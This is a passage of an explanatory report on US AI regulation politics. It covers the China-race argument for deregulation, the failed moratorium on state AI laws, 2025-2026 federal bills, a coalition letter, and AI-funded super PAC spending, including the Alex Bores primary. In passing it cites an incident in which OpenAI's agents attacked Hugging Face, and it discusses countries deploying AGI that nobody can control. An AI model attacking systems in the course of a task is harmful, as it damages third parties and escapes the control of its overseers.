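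Campaigners argue that a careful AI company loses its place to a careless one, which is why they want rules that bind every company. Their opponents reply that a careful country also loses its place to a careless one, and that Congress cannot pass a law that binds China. This reply deserves serious consideration from anyone persuaded by the campaigners' argument, because the reasoning is nearly the same.

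People can make this argument while believing that AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri notes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work, such as extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest, but that a country level with its rival would have no time to spare. The Oxford model of competing teams supports him to some extent, since a leader far enough ahead in that model takes every precaution.

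The argument about China is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which hardly any campaigner wants. It is much weaker against requirements to publish a safety plan or report an accident. To use it against such rules, Cruz would have to show that they would slow the United States enough to endanger its position against China.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of frontier AI, argues that Americans largely created the story of a race with China for superintelligence. In The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and its leaders have not made it a national target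 but want existing AI to spread through the economy. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage making the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are racing one another and use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

In Transformer, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors gives more evidence that China is not racing for AGI. China's main plan for AI, called AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan China published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power in one project, which a state racing for AGI would probably have to do. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

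The article also shows how useful the story has been to American companies. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

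The claim that China is racing the United States on AI can serve the people who make it and still be true. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China could also have a secret programme that its public plans don't mention. Abiri, who also opposes deregulation, sees more evidence that China is racing than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in critical AI technologies. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, which reduced the burden on domestic firms.

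The two accounts are compatible if China is competing hard for economic and technological strength but not racing to build superintelligence. In that case, Ó hÉigeartaigh has a good answer to people who fear that Beijing will soon dominate the world through AGI, but a weaker one for a senator who worries about losing export markets or military technology. China could also copy an American superintelligence a few months later, even if it had never tried to build one first.

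Chinese regulation is a problem for Cruz's side too. China still requires developers to register algorithms and pass security assessments, and it makes AI services follow "core socialist values". American companies would therefore not be the only ones regulated, though China's rules are meant to protect the Communist Party's control as much as the public's safety.

### Would fewer rules keep America ahead?

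Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushed systems take away.

Abiri doubts that a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3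 billion in China. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who carry their knowledge to new jobs.

Some of this convergence may be an artefact of the tests. When the best models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer measure the differences between them. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. More importantly, the data stop in early 2025. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. Abiri concedes that a temporary lead might be worth the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

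He also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He writes that environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD without destroying the car industry. Much of the research on this question concerns pollution, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. However, supporters of the race argument fear that a country that loses six months in AI may never catch up, whereas a carmaker can recover with its next model.

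On security, Abiri argues that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and propaganda easier in the near term and later put biological weapons within reach of more people. In the long run, countries might deploy AGI that nobody can control.

His evidence that AI spreads quickly suggests that racing achieves little, but also that American rules alone cannot keep people safe. If Chinese developers can match a dangerous model within months and publish their version for anyone to use, an American safety law only delays the danger. Congress would then also need to pursue an agreement with China, which is much harder than passing a law.

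### A race that both countries could lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the case against racing to readers who care most about national security. Its first warning is that America might lose, and its second is that racing could start a war. Governments can't count AI capabilities by satellite as they can missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win. If one seemed close to superintelligence, the other might attack to stop it from getting there. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis to begin. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that an attack would happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see nothing worth attacking.

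The third risk is that the winner loses control of its own system. A race leaves less time for alignment research and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together. In reply to Aschenbrenner, the paper argues that his plan works only if America uses its lead for safety, but the Trump administration promises "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. The plan also assumes that China would neither strike first nor refuse America's terms.

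The paper warns that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one, though it does not say that China is already racing. It also points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd if the government believed it was in a race for survival.

The paper's discussion of remedies is less encouraging for groups that want a treaty. According to the paper, countries would probably not accept the inspections that a ban requires, and better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. The paper presents sharing safety research as more promising. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. A senator could support something similar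 for AI without trusting China. But the idea will have little appeal to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but invoking China failed in the largest test of that claim so far.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without it. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill.

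Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, 260 state legislators and more than 100 civil society organisations. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were on the same side as consumer groups, child safety campaigners, musicians and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. They could oppose the moratorium without agreeing about superintelligence, or even about whether AI needed strict rules. A governor could object because it took power from the states, and a songwriter because it threatened laws against copying a singer's voice.

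Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the deciding role. Her state had passed a law of that kind to protect musicians. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety, but then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. She and Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

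Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove it once he knew it would fail, and other supporters probably did the same. The vote is also weak evidence of what senators thought about a race between companies, because the final negotiations focused on children and musicians. Campaigners can fairly claim to have helped build the coalition, but state officials had their own powers to defend and would have fought the moratorium anyway.

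House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Those laws stayed in force because a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

### Bills in Congress

Cruz had also introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations for two years at a time while they tested new products. Cruz presented it as part of a plan to keep America ahead. Public Citizen opposed it, saying companies would use the public as test subjects.

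Later that month Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through a government testing programme before deploying them. Two years earlier Blumenthal had said that a pause would not happen. He still did not support one, but his bill would let the government delay a release.

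Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to combine preemption with oversight in the Great American AI Act, which they published in draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page text would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

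On paper, the federal bill would give campaigners something on audits, which even Illinois will require only once a year. But they could no longer turn to the states if the federal rules proved weak. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering laws "related to AI development", which is what the laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate.

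Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan is a Democrat, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Consumer groups and groups worried about catastrophe thus had separate reasons to resist the same text, as they had in 2025.

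On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that Cruz was negotiating a more ambitious Senate plan with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

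This is a remarkable change for Cruz, who had campaigned a year earlier to free companies from rules. He said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. The power to block a release goes further than anything in the state laws, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules would let China take the lead. Cruz may be treating a few extreme dangers as exceptions, which would allow him to hold both views.

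| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Stop states from regulating AI for ten years, later cut to five | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| SANDBOX Act (2025) | Exempt companies from some federal rules while they test products | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Require government testing before deployment | Not passed |
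| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Suspend state laws on AI development for three years; require audits twice a year | Not passed |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal (September 2026) | Create a duty of care and a power to block models; override state laws | Not passed |

### The letter of 16 September

Two days after Stan's article, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published. They demanded that the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and that independent auditors be required to examine both the models and how companies develop them. They also demanded that any federal law set a minimum that states may exceed.

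The letter cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts to support these demands. It describes the companies' recent offers to give outsiders access as progress but says voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Carson had made the same point in his article about Amodei's essay.

Its signers include much of the movement. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed, as did Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. All of them endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", language that many consumer and digital rights groups had avoided in 2023. Alex Bores and MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed as individuals. ControlAI, PauseAI and the AI Now Institute are not on the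 list.

The letter does not ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which made it easier for moderate groups to sign. It also does not mention competition between companies or the rivalry with China. The signers probably disagree about China, as Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen do, but omitting the subject left senators without an answer to the objection they were most likely to hear.

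Reuters had reported the duty of care and the power to block models before the coalition sent its letter, so the letter cannot have produced them, though earlier lobbying by the same groups might have. The Senate plan and the letter both call for real government power over dangerous models, but they conflict over state laws. Stan reports that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which is close to the coalition's position on testing.

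### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

Broad coalitions have beaten preemption twice, in July and December 2025, but they have not yet got a federal law on frontier AI through Congress. The American system makes this outcome likely even for a popular cause, because opponents can stop a bill at any one of several stages. A bill usually has to get through committees in both chambers, win 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto.

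A coalition can also block a bill without resolving its members' disagreements. The governors, musicians and safety groups of 2025 all wanted the same sentence removed. To pass a law, they would have to agree on who runs the tests, which models the law covers, what happens when a model fails, and what states may still do. The September letter is a partial step towards such agreement, but it sets minimum conditions and leaves the details to the Senate.

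The China argument also affects the two tasks differently. It did not save the moratorium, because senators could vote to leave state powers alone without voting for any new rule on AI companies. But a senator who votes for a federal power to stop a release has to explain what happens if a Chinese company releases a similar model the next day. Abiri's evidence that leads are brief, and the prospect of sharing safety research with Beijing, would help the senator explain that more than a warning about careless companies would.

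Each side can stop the law the other wants. Companies want Congress to replace the state laws, and most campaign groups will not accept that without strong federal standards. While they are deadlocked, developers have to follow the rules of California, New York and Illinois, which gives companies a reason to offer concessions. The Senate's proposal to pair replacing state laws with a power to block models looks like the beginning of such a bargain. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

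## Funding, lobbying and election spending

In the election for the Congress that meets in January 2027, AI money paid for campaigns on both sides of the argument over regulation. Super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate, did most of the spending. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Companies and advocacy organisations also pay for lobbyists, research and advertising between elections, and public records cover part of this spending.

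| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Quarterly spending, and the bills and government bodies lobbied | Which lawmakers the lobbyists met, what they asked for, and most advertising |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | Super PACs' donors and payments | People who give to a non-profit that then funds a super PAC |
| US tax returns of non-profits | Income, spending, assets and the highest salaries | Most donors' names, and anything from about the past year |
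| EU Transparency Register | Organisations' own accounts of their lobbying costs and funding | Exact sums for companies, which report ranges |

The largest disclosure gap concerns 501(c)(4)s, a type of American non-profit named after a section of the tax code. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that these groups don't have to name their donors and can wait until their annual tax return to disclose how much they have raised. If a group buys campaign advertisements or gives to a super PAC, the payment becomes public, but its donors can stay anonymous.

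### Donors to the groups that warn about the race

The Future of Life Institute's finances are easier to follow than most groups', partly because the German parliament's lobby register publishes the institute's audited accounts. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The figures below come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* and, for 2025, from the institute's own *Financial Statements*.

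| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $549.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | −$85.6m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.7m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.3m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.4m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

The Future of Life Institute's income was negative in 2022 because it sold assets at a $90 million loss. Nearly all its spending that year went to other charities as grants, which the institute put at $372.7 million. Claims that it has an endowment of more than half a billion dollars are therefore several years out of date.

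The Future of Life Institute still describes Buterin's gift as partly an endowment. Its *Finances* page reports that it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its costs from the endowment. Yet its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* list $21.1 million in donations that year. Both statements can be true if a related organisation now holds the endowment and pays it out as donations. In 2025, one donor provided 99 percent of the institute's income. That donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. Lightcone's tax returns would show whether it received part of the money that the institute gave away in 2022.

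The institute probably depends largely on Buterin's gift, but he has less power over it than an annual donor would. He gave the money without conditions, and the institute says he has no role in its decisions. It refuses money from the large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has more say in the institute, which he helped found and whose board he still sits on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names him as a funder of its 2025 grants, which came to about $34 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the 89 recipients by subject and put AI's share at 86 percent. Tallinn also backs ControlAI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

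Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of work on AI safety. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024 and that Jaan Tallinn gave away more than $51 million that year. Both figures are rough estimates that don't come from filings. They also include much technical research, so they overstate what the two donors spend on campaigning.

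### Comparing lobbying totals

In 2024, the institute spent $17.4 million in total, including salaries, research grants and work in Europe. That year, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Because the institute's total covers more than lobbying, it does not show that the institute outspent OpenAI ten to one on lobbying.

The institute's own lobbying spending is a fairer comparison. Longterm Wiki puts it at $360,000 but doesn't give a year. That would be about a fifth of OpenAI's total for 2024. Meta, another frontier developer, reported $24.4 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Companies also lobby through trade associations, whose reports do not break down spending by member and do not always separate AI from other technology issues.

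European figures also don't separate AI from other lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU register in 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million two years earlier. That total covers everything from advertising rules to competition law. The technology industry almost certainly spends far more on lobbying than the groups that warn about AI, but the figures don't show how much more it spends on lobbying about AI.

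### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, Stan reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

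Its main opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second donation, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either one to influence the election of any candidate. The company described the money as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

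The restriction separates Anthropic from election advertising less than it seems to, because when the company pays for a non-profit's research and public education, other donors' money becomes available for elections. People at Anthropic also gave money that the restriction did not cover. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million to the super PAC side of the network. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* names two Anthropic researchers among the early individual donors, one of them Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over its safety culture.

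A Transformer article criticises Public First Action for hiding its donors while demanding transparency from AI companies. At the time, the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. By early November the total was $24.3 million, according to the FEC figures in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) for the group's three super PACs. If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, all of this money came from donors other than Anthropic, whose names are not public.

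Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but its offshoot Build American AI, which buys policy advertisements, does not have to disclose who pays for them. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported Build American AI's plans for a multimillion-dollar campaign.

In a separate dispute, the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter election law, complained to the FEC in May 2026 about two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of using shell companies to conceal how they spend their money. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each PAC had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations that registered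 on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the payments had passed $30 million (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks adapted their messages to each party's voters. Leading the Future funded advertisements that promoted a Democrat in Utah as someone who "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also ran advertisements for and against Trump's politics. A candidate's victory after such a campaign is therefore very weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

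### The Alex Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. Jerry Nadler's retirement had left the seat open, and the district was so Democratic that the real contest was the primary on 23 June 2026.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, Stan reports. It had opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. It called his views extreme and described him as the candidate of OpenAI's main competitor. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores's rivals repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy family member who was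 also running, told him, "You’re in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

Bores cited the attacks as evidence of his independence. He said that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because they feared the law he had passed, and that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies. This appeal brought in money, including a pledge of about $3.5 million from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic. Larsen said he made the pledge because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates".

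More outside AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him. Stan puts the spending in his favour at about $15 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million in total from the two networks for and against him, which leaves about $13 million on his side. He still finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly.

The voters did not reject AI regulation, since they chose between two candidates who supported it. Leading the Future could call the result a victory because the man it opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, had supported the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said that his own side would "win either way".

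The result also cannot show whether the attacks worked. Bores might have lost by more without his supporters' money, or he might have attracted little attention or money without the attacks. His previous job at Palantir, a technology company that works on immigration enforcement, was also an issue in the very liberal district. Any of these factors, or Lasher's own strengths, could have moved votes.

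Outside money often backs losing candidates. Across the 2026 primaries, 54 percent of it supported the eventual nominee, according to *Did the money win?* (2026) by PaidForPolitics, a website that analyses FEC filings. In the general election, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but this does not mean that money decided those races, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win anyway.

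Leading the Future may have cared less about the Manhattan race than about influencing other politicians. Sledge traces its approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished opponents of the industry and rewarded its friends in both parties. Such spending succeeds if it leads a legislator in another state to quietly drop an AI bill. Bores warned of this effect, though he also told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny notes. Researchers could test for deterrence by checking whether legislators facing close elections became less likely to sponsor AI bills after the spending began.

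### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, about two-fifths of it on the Bores race. The networks were much more cautious afterwards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the money would expand the industry's influence in the autumn, but Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

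Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a competitive general election race in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

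This may not be a defeat for the industry's arguments, because Democrats won control of Congress and Republicans lost close races whoever paid for their advertisements. PaidForPolitics found that SLF PAC, the biggest outside spender of the general election, had put only 3 percent of its $345 million behind winners. Republicans backed by Public First Action faced the same disadvantage as those backed by Leading the Future.

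Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Either AI network could produce a similar record by giving small sums to candidates in safe seats.

The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of what voters thought, because they were at least about AI. Stan reports that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over them with helping Democrats in important races. But someone can vote against a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or the local water supply without ever having heard the warning that competition makes developers careless.

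### Do a few rich donors manufacture the alarm?

Opponents of the safety movement say that a handful of wealthy people pay for its research, letters, advertisements and lobbyists, and that lawmakers therefore mistake a small group's fears for a broad consensus. Funding figures give this charge some support. The Future of Life Institute depends almost entirely on one donor, and in 2025 it gave $26.7 million to other charities. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient Giving has supplied about 60 percent of outside funding for AI safety. Groups that appear independent of one another may therefore share a funder.

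Campaigners can reply that a claim may be true whoever paid for it. A rich donor can pay someone to warn about rogue AI agents, but no donor made OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. This reply is stronger against the accusation that the danger is invented than against the milder one that donors decide which dangers the public hears about. Tallinn's money helps ControlAI explain the risk of extinction to members of Parliament, while people harmed by an automated welfare decision may have nobody to arrange such meetings.

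Campaigners also say that their opponents outspend them. Their opponents do spend more on lobbying, and the opposing election network said it had raised more money, although the two networks' figures date from different months. In the Bores race, however, opponents did not outspend them. Having less money also does not make a group more representative of the public.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, their leaders and their investors, including Anthropic's contributions. On this view, both networks, including the safety side's, let a few rich people drown out ordinary voters. The criticism is fair as far as election money goes, but the two networks sought different policies. Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, a power that most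 respondents to the polls on regulation would probably support.

### Legal pressure and dependence on funders

Companies can also use questions about funding against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plans to turn from a non-profit into a more conventional company. It sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

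A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California bill that Encode was sponsoring, and accused the company of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI by filing a brief in support of Musk, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding such groups.

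The question was reasonable to ask of the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had funded its first grant programme. It is less clear how messages about a state safety bill related to OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn’t seem great". The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law that autumn, but a small group that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers to answer it, even if it has nothing to hide.

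Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. According to *The Influence Machine*, he traced a news site to consulting firms linked to Leading the Future's network. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, and it targeted advocacy organisations.

Groups may also hold back to avoid offending their own supporters. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement, claimed that some organisations privately backed its criticism of Anthropic but feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name them, so others cannot check the claim, and he had an interest in making the statement's support look wider than its list of signers.

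The fear he described is at least plausible. Tallinn owns a stake in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, used to run Open Philanthropy. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, many of its employees can also afford to become large donors. A group that criticises the company could offend its current funders and lose future ones.

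Yet some groups with such ties did sign. Max Tegmark sits on the Future of Life Institute's board with Tallinn, and Andrea Miotti's ControlAI receives money from Tallinn, but both men signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Almost all the institute's money comes from a related foundation, which may make signing easier for Tegmark than for the head of a group that has to persuade outside donors every year. A researcher could test Hendrycks's claim by asking organisations that did not sign for their reasons, with a promise of anonymity, and comparing the answers of those with and without donors linked to Anthropic.
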